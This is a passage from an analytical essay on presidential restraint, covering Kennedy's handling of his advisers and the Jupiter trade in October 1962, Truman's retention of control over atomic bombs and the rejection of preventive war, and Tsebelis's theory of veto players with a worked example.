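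### The chiefs in the Cabinet Room, 19 October

By Friday morning Kennedy had tentatively chosen the blockade. He began his meeting with the chiefs by explaining why an attack on Cuba might lead to the loss of Berlin, and they disagreed one after another. In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, LeMay warned that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles in the woods, though the editors note that the missiles were far too large for that. LeMay then compared the blockade to the appeasement at Munich, which was also a personal insult because Kennedy's father had supported appeasing Hitler while ambassador in London.

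Admiral Anderson assured Kennedy that the Navy could carry out a blockade, but recommended an attack. His recommendation fits poorly with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", because the blockade would have been the Navy's own operation. General Wheeler said that combining an air strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk. General Shoup of the Marines asked why missiles in Cuba mattered so much when the Soviet Union already had far more aimed at the United States and nobody had proposed attacking Russia. He still concluded that if Kennedy wanted to remove the threat, he would have to go in with full force.

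Kennedy took up Shoup's doubt and used it several times. He said the missiles added to the danger but did not create it. Earlier in the meeting, he had predicted that the Soviets would retaliate because they could not let the Americans "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". LeMay had replied that the Soviets backed down when the United States took a strong stand, as in Lebanon in 1958.

After Shoup had spoken, LeMay turned to public opinion, which he admitted was not quite his area. He said many American citizens would think a blockade a weak response, and he told President Kennedy he was in "a pretty bad fix". Kennedy replied, "You're in there with me." By reminding an elected politician what voters would think, LeMay was using outside support as a bargaining advantage, much as the model predicts.

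Historians disagree about how the meeting affected Kennedy. Sheldon Stern, who has written a narrative history of the tapes, argues in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* that Kennedy came to tell the chiefs his decision, not to consult them. Naftali and Zelikow think that he left less sure of his decision. Bundy had switched overnight from favoring no action to favoring a surprise air strike, and had told Kennedy so. According to Bundy's private notes, Kennedy asked him just before leaving Washington to keep the air strike open until he returned. As the meeting broke up, McNamara told Taylor to have the chiefs work out both the blockade and the strike in detail.

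Bundy had reason to stress in his notes that his own option was still under consideration, but McNamara's instruction is on the tape. Together, the notes and the tape suggest that the choice was still open. The chiefs could not make Kennedy attack, though they may have moved him a little towards it.

The larger debate took place the same day at the State Department and was not taped. According to the minutes that Naftali and Zelikow use, Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor agreed with Bundy on an air strike. McNamara disagreed. George Ball, the under secretary of state, whom historians often count among the early opponents of bombing, said he was wavering. Robert Kennedy said with a grin that a surprise attack was not in American traditions, but that he favoured action that would give the Soviets a chance to pull back.

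In Allison's version, Robert Kennedy told this meeting that the president could not possibly order an air strike, but the minutes support only a milder version. They also suggest that the alliance against bombing was less solid than the powerful coalition Allison described as in place by Wednesday evening. Two days later, more people in the room spoke for the strike than against it.

### The Jupiter missiles

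The fifteen Jupiters in Turkey were poor weapons. They took hours to fire, they were inaccurate, and a sniper's bullet could have disabled one. They were militarily useful only in a first strike. Turkey valued them for prestige, and because the agreement meant that neither Turkey nor the United States could fire them without the other's consent.

According to several memoirs, Kennedy had ordered the Jupiter missiles removed from Turkey before the crisis and was dismayed to find them still there. Allison accepted this story, which fits a model in which officials frustrate their president. Barton Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?*, found otherwise. Kennedy's own administration had installed the missiles in late 1961 to honour a promise by Eisenhower, and they became operational only around July 1962. A directive of 23 August 1962 only asked what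 could be done to remove them. Bernstein warned that scholars who use the model expect bureaucracies to disobey, so they will readily believe a story in which one does and then use the model to explain it.

American officials discussed trading away the Jupiter missiles well before Khrushchev asked for their removal. Stevenson told Kennedy on 17 October that missile bases anywhere should be negotiable. McNamara said on the 19th and 20th that the United States would have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy, and perhaps more. Kennedy would not open with such an offer, but agreed that at the right time he would have to acknowledge he was willing to make it. On the 24th Ball cabled the ambassador in Ankara to ask how Turkey would react to losing the missiles, and whether a missile submarine or a joint NATO force might compensate for them.

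When Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey on Saturday 27 October, nearly all of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade. Khrushchev's private letter of the night before had not mentioned Turkey, so a settlement with fewer concessions now seemed available. The new demand was also public, so agreeing to it would look like abandoning an ally under pressure.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern's article for History News Network, recounts the taped argument over the proposed trade. Kennedy said that refusing it would put him in an "insupportable position", because to any rational man it would "look like a very fair trade". Nitze reported that the Turks considered it anathema, and Ball said that even approaching them would be extremely unsettling. Bundy warned that a trade would put the United States in real trouble with its allies,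 and said that everyone in the government who dealt with them agreed. Llewellyn Thompson objected that it would leave Soviet planes and technicians in Cuba.

Kennedy answered that in a day or so he might have to order 500 sorties over seven days, and possibly an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". He said that once the blood started to flow, NATO's courage would go quickly and everyone would decide the missile trade had been a good offer.

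The advisers wanted to reply to the Friday letter and leave the Saturday demand aside. Robert Kennedy later took credit for this idea, which became known as the "Trollope ploy", after the Victorian novelist's device of a woman treating a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. On the tapes, President Kennedy agreed to try it but kept predicting that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again. Stern concludes that he went along largely to placate the committee.

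### Going around the committee

At the end of the late afternoon meeting, Kennedy invited eight people into the Oval Office: McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, Rusk, Ball, Bundy, Sorensen, Thompson and the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, who was about to see Ambassador Dobrynin. Rusk suggested telling Dobrynin that a public exchange was impossible, but that the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The group quickly agreed. Stern adds that Robert Kennedy was to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it.

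His own record of the conversation is more guarded. According to the memorandum that Bernstein quotes, he told Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo, but that he was sure "these matters could be resolved satisfactorily" after some time had passed.

The rest of the ExComm did not know. The committee met again at nine o'clock, little more than an hour after the talk with Dobrynin began. According to the minutes, Robert Kennedy summed up its strategy as waiting one more day before deciding whether to accept the Soviet trade. Bundy, who had been in the Oval Office, also helped draft instructions telling the ambassador to NATO not to hint at any readiness to meet the Soviet demand.

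In choosing whom to include in the Oval Office meeting, Kennedy may have cared as much about secrecy as about opinions. Dillon, McCone, Taylor and Nitze, who had all favoured an air strike, were absent, but so was Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who asked that day why the government should not accept the trade. Bundy was present although he had argued for bombing a week earlier. The next day Kennedy rang three former presidents and misled them about the terms. When Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions, Kennedy said that there was only the promise not to invade.

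Rivals block a leader by refusing something he needs from them, such as a vote, money or obedience. On 27 October, Kennedy wanted the milder course and most of his committee resisted it. He got part of what he wanted by not telling them, which was possible because he needed no vote to send his brother to the Soviet ambassador. Collective decision-making was an obstacle to the settlement in this case, though the advisers' objections are one reason the concession was private and hedged.

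He also had a plan in reserve. Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to hold a proposal that U Thant, the secretary-general, could announce as his own. The United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba. Kennedy could then accept the UN's plan without seeming to give in to Moscow. Almost nobody else knew of it, and Stern notes that Rusk kept the secret for more than twenty-five years.

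### How positions moved

The table draws on Allison, Naftali and Zelikow, Bernstein and Stern.

| | 16–18 October | 19–21 October | 26–27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Air strike, then blockade | Reopens the air strike, then orders the blockade | Wants to accept a trade |
| McNamara | Missiles matter little; then blockade | Against a strike; expects to give up the Jupiters | Joins in the private assurance |
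| Robert Kennedy | Against a surprise attack | Action that leaves the Soviets a way out | Prefers the Friday letter; delivers the assurance |
| Bundy | Diplomacy, then no action | Air strike | Against a trade; joins in the assurance |
| Rusk | Air strike | Presents the case for the blockade | Against a public trade; suggests the assurance |
| McCone | Air strike | Air strike | Against a trade |
| Stevenson | Negotiate over bases | Trade Guantanamo or the Jupiters | Still thinks a trade reasonable |
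| Joint Chiefs | Attack | Attack | Attack |

McCone, Stevenson and the Joint Chiefs changed their views the least. The others changed theirs, several more than once, while holding the same jobs throughout. Bundy went from favoring diplomacy to favoring bombing within three days. For most of these officials, the latest news from Moscow or the latest argument in the meetings predicts their views better than their jobs do.

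### Three explanations of the restraint

One explanation is that advisers slowed an early move towards air strikes. This fits the events of 16 to 18 October, when President Kennedy went from wanting to bomb to preferring a blockade while McNamara and Robert Kennedy argued against bombing. Ball is a weaker example because he was still undecided on the 19th. None of these advisers could stop the president, only persuade him, and his concern about Berlin gave him a reason of his own to change his mind.

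Stern credits Kennedy with holding back the attack. His evidence is strongest for 27 October, when the president argued for the trade almost alone, and he thinks the committee's resistance made Kennedy more determined. Bernstein, writing long before the tapes were open, relied on written minutes and described a less steady man, who seemed sometimes ready to accept a trade and sometimes to be preparing for war. The tapes preserve the repetition and irritation that a note-taker leaves out, so they are better evidence of how hard Kennedy pushed. But they do not refute Bernstein's impression that he was sometimes preparing for war. At nine on the evening of 27 October, Kennedy called up twenty-four air reserve squadrons and decided that American planes would bomb the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired on any more surveillance flights.

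Late on Saturday afternoon, by Bernstein's account, the Joint Chiefs and some others, presumably including McNamara, proposed that the United States disable the Jupiters, tell Moscow that it had done so, and then attack Cuba. A majority seemed to be moving towards supporting this when Kennedy adjourned the meeting. The evidence is thin. It consists of a draft message to NATO and one participant's memory, and both Bundy and Sorensen denied knowing of any such plan. If the account is accurate, it illustrates how bargaining can fail to produce a moderate proposal. The plan combined the concession that the doves wanted with the attack that the hawks wanted, and the attack might have killed 15,000 to 20,000 Soviet soldiers.

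A simpler explanation is that time mattered more than debate. The Air Force could not be ready for a full-scale strike before 21 October, so none could happen in the first five days, whatever officials argued. Because secrecy held, Kennedy did not have to respond in public before he was ready. Allison remarked that presidents generally try to keep their options open until time has cleared up the uncertainties, and Kennedy did so on the 19th and the 27th. On the 27th he postponed the reprisal for the downed U-2 by a day, which was enough because Khrushchev's acceptance arrived the next morning.

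Delay did not favour restraint by itself, though, because it gave officials time to change their minds in either direction. Bundy went from supporting inaction to supporting bombing overnight. Each day also brought more missiles closer to readiness, and Admiral Anderson objected to a blockade partly because it would give the Russians time to assemble them. The delay probably would not have led to a blockade if nobody had been arguing for one.

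### Did Kennedy need to bargain?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972) made the most direct attack on the model in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. He objected that it treats the president as one player among many, when the president chooses most of the others and sets the rules. The president appoints the department heads, who share his outlook more than a random group of candidates would. He decides who can speak to him, and he can dismiss people who persist in disagreeing. Robert Kennedy had a role in the missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, not because his office entitled him to one. President Kennedy also overruled the ExComm's decision to retaliate for the loss of a U-2.

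Krasner also disputed the claim that officials' positions depend on the offices they hold. The secretary of defense was one of the more dovish members of the ExComm, Acheson held no office, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department. Krasner thought the model was dangerous as well as wrong. If nobody can control the government, he argued, voters have no reason to punish its leaders, and nobody is to blame for the war in Vietnam. He did accept that agencies can settle policy among themselves when the president is not paying attention, but Kennedy was paying very close attention in October 1962.

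Robert Art also argued, in a 1973 critique that Bendor and Hammond quote, that senior officials often share the same assumptions. They unanimously backed the use of force in Korea in 1950 and the Dominican Republic in 1965 once they had decided that nothing less would work. If officials all think alike, it makes little sense to explain policy by the bargaining among them.

Art also argued that a president has more room to do what he wants when his senior advisers disagree. Bernstein noticed the same thing about 27 October, when Kennedy never faced a united committee, "only shifting majorities". Kennedy could use these divisions to avoid a war, but a president who wanted one could have found supporters on the same committee, so divided advisers do not necessarily restrain a leader.

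Bendor and Hammond asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They found that subordinates have leverage when they have powerful friends outside the executive branch, or when they know something the president does not. Influence based on such knowledge would not usually look like bargaining, because an official who haggles alerts the president that he is missing something.

Bendor and Hammond also distinguished disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts. People with different goals have to bargain, but people who share a goal and differ over how to reach it will normally try persuasion first. Kennedy and LeMay both wanted to keep Berlin, but they disagreed about what the Soviets would do there if the United States bombed Cuba. Bendor and Hammond found little logrolling, splitting of differences or strategic leaking in the ExComm. They concluded that the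 blockade was not an accidental product of bargaining, because Kennedy preferred it and ordered it. They also called the bureaucratic politics model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it contained so many variables.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Allison had claimed that an official's post reliably predicts his position only on matters such as budgets, so a dovish secretary of defense does not refute him, although the example makes the proposition less useful in a crisis. Bendor and Hammond say that Allison offered no evidence that Kennedy preferred another option. That is true of the weekend when Kennedy made the decision, but Allison's account begins with Kennedy wanting an air strike. The first of Bendor and Hammond's two exceptions also did apply. Kennedy worried about NATO, Congress and public opinion, so advisers who could appeal to those audiences had some influence over what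 he could concede openly.

A defender can also answer that the model always counted persuasion as part of bargaining. Following Neustadt, Allison described an official's main task as convincing others that their own responsibilities require what he wants done. On this view McNamara exercised power on 17 October even though he could not have vetoed anything. But this reply makes the model less distinct from Model I, because good arguments would also influence Model I's single rational decision-maker. The bargaining model still differs in that somebody in the room had to think of the argument, believe it, and have the president's trust. A group chosen differently might have lacked such a person, which is the point of the comparison with April 1961.

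### Whether the attack would otherwise have happened

Influential people wanted to attack Cuba. In the first week no adviser had a veto, so the obstacle was Kennedy's own judgment, which McNamara and Robert Kennedy helped to form. Nobody can say with confidence how much the two men contributed. Kennedy put the Berlin argument to the chiefs in his own words, but he may have taken it from Bundy, who had opposed action for the same reason until the night before, or from someone else.

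Allison's claim about April 1961 is the best available answer to what would have happened without those advisers, but it is a guess. Kennedy also learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion that month to distrust confident military advice. Had he faced the missiles before then, more than his choice of advisers would have been different. Division among officials probably made an early strike less likely, but the evidence does not establish that it prevented one.

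On 27 October the restraint came more clearly from one person, Kennedy, and owed little to rivals blocking each other. He called off the reprisal, resisted his committee over Turkey and sent his brother to Dobrynin. Even so, most of the advisers who opposed the trade wanted to test Khrushchev's Friday offer first, not go to war immediately. If Kennedy had followed them and left out the private assurance, Khrushchev might still have accepted, or he might have held out for a deal on Turkey until the Americans ran out of patience.

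The recordings cannot settle this, and they have other limits. Kennedy controlled the recorder and knew when it was running, so he may have said some things for posterity. The tapes do not include the private conversations between Kennedy and his brother Robert, or the State Department meetings where the blockade took shape. No tape could show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Bernstein thought in 1980 that the documents did not show whether Kennedy would have accepted a public trade or invaded. Rusk's later account of the Cordier plan makes a public trade look more likely, but it is one man's recollection of an arrangement that Kennedy never had to use.

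## Truman's control of the atomic bomb and the rejection of preventive war

Kennedy could hold his advisers back in October 1962 because nobody else could order an attack. For nuclear weapons, that arrangement went back to Harry Truman, president from April 1945 to January 1953. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) argues that Truman took sole control over the use of atomic bombs because he did not want anyone to use them again. This kind of restraint works in the opposite way to rivalry, because it keeps other officials out of the decision and depends on the one who remains being unwilling to act.

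### The order of 10 August 1945

Truman had no such control over the first two bombs. The strike order of 25 July 1945, reproduced on the US government's OSTI history site as *Handy to Spaatz*, named four Japanese cities and told the air commander to drop further bombs on them "as soon as made ready". Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it, and Truman put nothing in writing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's part "one of noninterference", according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

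Britain formally had more say over the bomb's use than the president did. In 1943 the United States had promised not to use the bomb against any other country without British consent. By early 1946 the two governments had reduced this to a requirement to consult, and in 1948 they cancelled the agreement. In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed.

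Wellerstein thinks Truman also misunderstood the plan. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. The day before, Stimson had shown him a telegram that listed the first bomb of the type already tested for about 6 August and the next for about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, so Truman may well have expected weeks between attacks. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

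On 10 August Groves told George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, in a memo that another bomb would be ready to drop in the first good weather after the 17th or 18th. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids".

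The Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* gives Groves some of the credit because he recommended holding back the shipment to give the Japanese government time. Groves later claimed credit himself, but Wellerstein doubts this because records from the time show Groves doing all he could to have the bomb ready soon. A shipping delay would still have left the generals free to drop the bomb later, and Truman's order took that choice away from them.

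By the three requirements for restraint, though, the order did not prevent an attack. Generals wanted to continue and the order blocked them, but Japan surrendered on 14 August, before the next bomb could have been ready. The order mattered because atomic bombing, which until 10 August would have continued if Truman did nothing, now required his approval.

### Who should hold the bombs

Truman kept this position after the war by controlling who held the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and allowed the president to transfer weapons to the armed forces. Congress did not specify who could order their use, but officers had no bombs to use unless the president transferred them.

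The services repeatedly asked for custody, meaning physical possession, of atomic bombs. They pressed hardest in 1948, when a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia in February and the blockade of West Berlin that summer made war seem closer. In May Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council (NSC) to settle who could authorize an atomic attack. He mentioned, as one possibility, that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do so on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

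On 21 July both sides met Truman at the White House. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, had the unanimous support of the chiefs and the three service secretaries. In Wellerstein's account, Forrestal argued that divided control could cause delay or confusion in a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle a weapon before using it, and that the services could store bombs closer to where they would need them. He added that experience with the bombs would improve later designs. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the AEC, answered that the real issue was national policy, and that the president had thought about it more than anyone alive.

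Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after hearing customers' complaints. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Royall objected that it made no sense to spend 98 per cent of the atomic budget on weapons if nobody would use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the bombs would stay with the AEC.

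Truman's remark about women and children comes from Lilienthal, who had won the argument and was plainly pleased. His notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), give the meeting's length as fifteen minutes. A shorter record from the military side, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), omits the remark but includes Truman's statement that he was responsible for using the bomb and proposed to keep that responsibility. The evidence that Truman insisted on control is therefore stronger than the evidence of his reasons, although Lilienthal heard him make similar remarks on other occasions that year.

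In September, the paper NSC-30 gave Royall the formal answer that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons. The NSC refused to rule out their use, because any sign of doubt might encourage a Soviet attack. A few days later, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision to use them, but that nobody need doubt he would make it if necessary.

### Korea and the dismissal of MacArthur

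*Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988) describes Truman as more willing to consider using the bomb than Wellerstein does. At his first meeting with his advisers after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman asked whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said they could, with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and nobody present objected.

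The generals were not eager to use the bomb in Korea. In July the chiefs set aside a suggestion by their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to Douglas MacArthur, the field commander. After China intervened in November, they wanted to reserve the bomb for covering an evacuation or preventing a "major military disaster". Even LeMay, who would urge Kennedy to bomb Cuba, opposed using it in Korea. State Department officials thought an atomic attack would split the United Nations and might lead to war with China. Truman did not have to overrule anyone that winter. Public opinion was probably not much of an obstacle either, since a majority of Americans supported using the bomb in Korea in November 1951, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*.

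Truman gave up part of his control in April 1951, while he was trying to get rid of MacArthur, who had publicly challenged the administration's policy of limiting the war and had powerful Republican friends. Truman could dismiss him, but the Joint Chiefs were reluctant at first. On 6 April Truman told Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the AEC, that enemy forces were massing and that he was sending complete atomic bombs across the Pacific. He promised to consult an NSC committee before using them, and Dean arranged the transfer of nine. Dingman notes that Truman's description of the danger was considerably more alarming than the intelligence reports reaching Washington.

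Dingman argues that sending the bombs was essential to winning over the chiefs because it showed them that Truman objected to MacArthur's public statements, not to the strategy behind them. It also let Bradley argue to his colleagues that Washington had to trust its field commander completely if atomic operations were possible. On Sunday 8 April, the chiefs agreed to support MacArthur's dismissal. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein also sees an unspoken bargain, in which the military received some bombs and accepted that it answered to civilians.

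An unspoken bargain leaves no document, so the evidence for this one is mainly its timing. Truman's diary entry for 7 April (Truman Library, 1951) records that his four closest advisers on the matter, including Bradley, all recommended dismissing MacArthur. If there was a bargain, it was therefore with the other chiefs. Truman may also have believed what he told Dean. In either case, MacArthur had allies in Congress, so Truman needed the support of men he could have replaced, and getting it weakened his control of the bombs.

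The bombers were first meant to go on to Okinawa, but they stopped at Guam. Norris, Arkin and Burr, using a Pentagon history, report that Truman named Vandenberg his personal representative to take custody, and that nine nuclear capsules reached Guam in late June, but Dingman reports that the bombers and their cargo went home at about that time. He also reports that Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if the enemy mounted a major air attack from outside Korea. Truman's control was looser that spring than his 1948 statements suggest.

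Civilian custody did not last. In September 1952 Truman approved rules that gave the Defense Department custody of the weapons kept abroad and as many of those at home as readiness required. By January 1961 the stockpile had passed 18,000 weapons, and the armed forces held 90 per cent of them, according to The President and the Bomb. Newer bombs had their cores sealed inside, and officials expected to need them at short notice. President Dwight Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

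### The case for attacking first

The generals who wanted custody were mostly thinking about a war that the Soviet Union might start, but some Americans wanted the United States to start one. They argued that the American lead in atomic weapons would shrink, so if war was coming, it was better to fight it soon. Marc Trachtenberg (1988), in *A "Wasting Asset"*, found such thinking surprisingly widespread between 1945 and 1954, including inside the government. Buhite and Hamel (1990), in *War for Peace*, follow the question to 1955.

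*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) identifies several advocates of preventive war. In a classified 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. An official report written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States. On this view, destroying that force first is self-defence.

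In December 1947 the board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The chiefs forwarded the report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, and wrote that the decision was political and his to make. Gentile treats this as preventive war, but the board's proposal is closer to pre-emption, which means attacking an enemy who seems about to strike.

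Two men publicly advocated preventive war in the summer of 1950. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that the country should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post for almost another year and then became ambassador to Ireland. Anderson told an interviewer that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". TIME's *Background For War* (1950) repeated the remark. Vandenberg removed him from the college, and he retired at the end of the year. Ofstie, who had kept his advocacy secret, later rose to command the Sixth Fleet. Other officers could advocate preventive war in private, so Anderson seems to have lost his job for doing so publicly.

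The government had by then written down its reasons for rejecting preventive war. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of *NSC-68*, a secret paper calling for a large military build-up. *NSC-68* took the argument for preventive war seriously but rejected it, mainly because the United States could attack effectively only with atomic weapons, which would do great damage but probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and a long war there would ruin the societies that the United States wanted to protect. A surprise attack would also be repugnant to many Americans and to even more of their allies, which would make it hard to build a stable order after a victory. The paper made one exception, saying that the United States should try to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on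 its way or about to begin.

Most of this reasoning weighs expected consequences, as the rational actor model predicts, and even the moral objection is presented partly as a drawback of winning. Trachtenberg goes further, arguing that American caution in late 1950 reflected a belief that the country was not yet ready for a general war. In January 1951 Walter Bedell Smith, the head of the CIA, told the NSC that the American lead was a wasting asset and that the time to exploit it was before Moscow had enough bombs to risk an atomic war. Dingman found no sign that anyone at the meeting disagreed.

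Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, considered the same argument. That September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the country into war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". He did not pursue the idea. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Ridgway, by then the Army's chief of staff, objected strongly. In August Eisenhower told reporters that a war that left cities in ruins could not be called preventive, and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The basic security policy his administration adopted that winter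 rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

### Whether the means were lacking

A simpler explanation is that the United States could not have won a preventive war. It had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to declassified government figures. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts 22 aircraft able to carry them in 1947, and barely 50 bombs in June 1948. The AEC kept the bomb totals from military planners. Their 1947 plan, Broiler, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow, and assumed that at least 100 would be available. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their B-29s lacked the range to return. Much of the target information was out of date, and crews might not have found some targets.

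By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, by Dingman's figures, but planners still did not expect a quick victory. Gentile reports that in May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon had estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The Strategic Air Command thought it would need three months to bomb the Soviet Union into submission. Meanwhile the Red Army could take Western Europe, which TIME thought would be worth more to the Soviet Union than everything American bombs could destroy.

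As American forces grew stronger, so did the Soviet ability to retaliate. The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 sometime between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. It tentatively suggested that 200 bombs, if they reached their targets, might knock the United States out of a war. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought nuclear dominance achievable or safe. A single rational leader could therefore have rejected preventive war in any year from 1945 to 1954, at first because it would probably fail and later because the Soviet Union could retaliate.

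But Truman's own choices were partly responsible for the weakness. When the services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 budget, he held them to less than $15 billion, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. He also made a sudden attack harder to organize by leaving the bombs with the AEC. And weakness does not explain why he did not use the bomb in Korea. The United States had enough bombs for that, and neither North Korea nor China had any, although their Soviet ally did.

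### One man's aversion

Good evidence shows that Truman hated the bomb and wanted to control it himself. It is less clear that his control kept anyone from using it. Wellerstein suggests, in Ross's summary, that the atomic age might have been far more destructive if Truman had given the military more control earlier. But the chiefs showed little wish to use the bomb in Korea in 1950, when its use was under discussion, so they might have held back even if the decision had been theirs.

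Truman's motives may also have been more mixed than Wellerstein allows. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, praises Wellerstein's book but notes that it overlooks Warner Schilling's study of the hydrogen bomb decision. Schilling argued that presidents tend to decide as little as they can, in order to keep their options open. Lauder thinks this supports Wellerstein, because it helps explain how Truman came to build an arsenal he disliked. But a wish to keep his options open could equally explain why Truman kept the authority to use the bomb, whether or not he found it abhorrent.

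American military weakness, followed by fear of Soviet retaliation, probably did most to keep the United States from starting a preventive war. Advocates of such a war never brought Truman a plan that he had to refuse. His aversion to using the bomb mattered more in the dispute over custody, when he decided against the wishes of almost the whole defence establishment, and it may have mattered in Korea. Division among officials contributed least. The AEC kept the weapons from the generals only while Truman supported it, and in April 1951 he needed one short conversation with its chairman to transfer nine bombs to the military.

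Truman's arrangement also gave any later president who wanted to use the bomb a free hand. Suppose that each president has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to, independently of the others. Over five presidents, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

That is the same as the chance for five officials who can each act alone, although the risk is spread over decades. If the secretary of defense also had to agree, with the same independent odds, the chance would be 1 per cent for each president and about 5 per cent over five presidents. The rules Truman approved in 1952 sent the president's order through the secretary of defense but gave the secretary no veto, and the president still has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

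## Veto players and when they block extreme policies

If the president needed the secretary of defense's agreement to use a nuclear weapon, the secretary would be what the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called a veto player. But presidents choose their secretaries of defense, and the veto would not change the risk if the secretary always wanted what the president wanted. Tsebelis distinguishes vetoes that make a policy harder to change from those that don't.

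### Vetoes and influence

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a government needs to change the status quo, the policy that stays in force without an agreement. Institutional veto players get this power from a constitution. An ordinary American law, for example, needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Partisan veto players are the parties in a coalition government, which need each other to stay in office. Turkey had a more direct veto, the right to refuse the firing of the Jupiter missiles.

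An adviser has influence but no veto. He can warn the president and perhaps change his mind, but the president can go ahead anyway. Tsebelis applies this distinction strictly and does not count the House of Lords as a veto player, because the Commons can overrule it.

A veto also restrains others only if they cannot get around it. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) gives the example of François Mitterrand, a Socialist president of France who for a time faced a right-wing majority. When he refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority passed the same measures through parliament as laws, which he could not veto.

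The power to delay falls between a veto and influence. Tsebelis notes that the House of Lords has sometimes killed a bill by delaying it until an election, after which everyone dropped it. His general theory leaves out such cases because it doesn't account for the players' impatience. That omission matters more in a crisis, when officials may have only days to act.

### A worked example

Suppose a government's policy lies on a scale from 0 (no force) to 10 (full invasion), and the status quo is 2. Three officials must all agree to any change. A's ideal policy is 9, B's is 4 and C's is 3. Each official prefers whichever of two policies is closer to his ideal.

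C's ideal policy is 3, one point from the status quo at 2, so he will accept only policies between 2 and 4. B will accept anything between 2 and 6, and A anything above 2. The winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, therefore runs from 2 to 4. The three might agree on a little more force, but A cannot get the near-invasion he wants.

Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, or how hard it is to change a policy significantly. A small winset allows only small changes, and the players may not make even those if reaching agreement takes a lot of effort.

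Taking away B's veto changes nothing, because B accepts every policy that A and C both accept. In Tsebelis's terms, A and C absorb B. A player prefers a proposal to the status quo if the player's ideal is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If 3 and 9 are both on that side, so is 4, because it lies between them.

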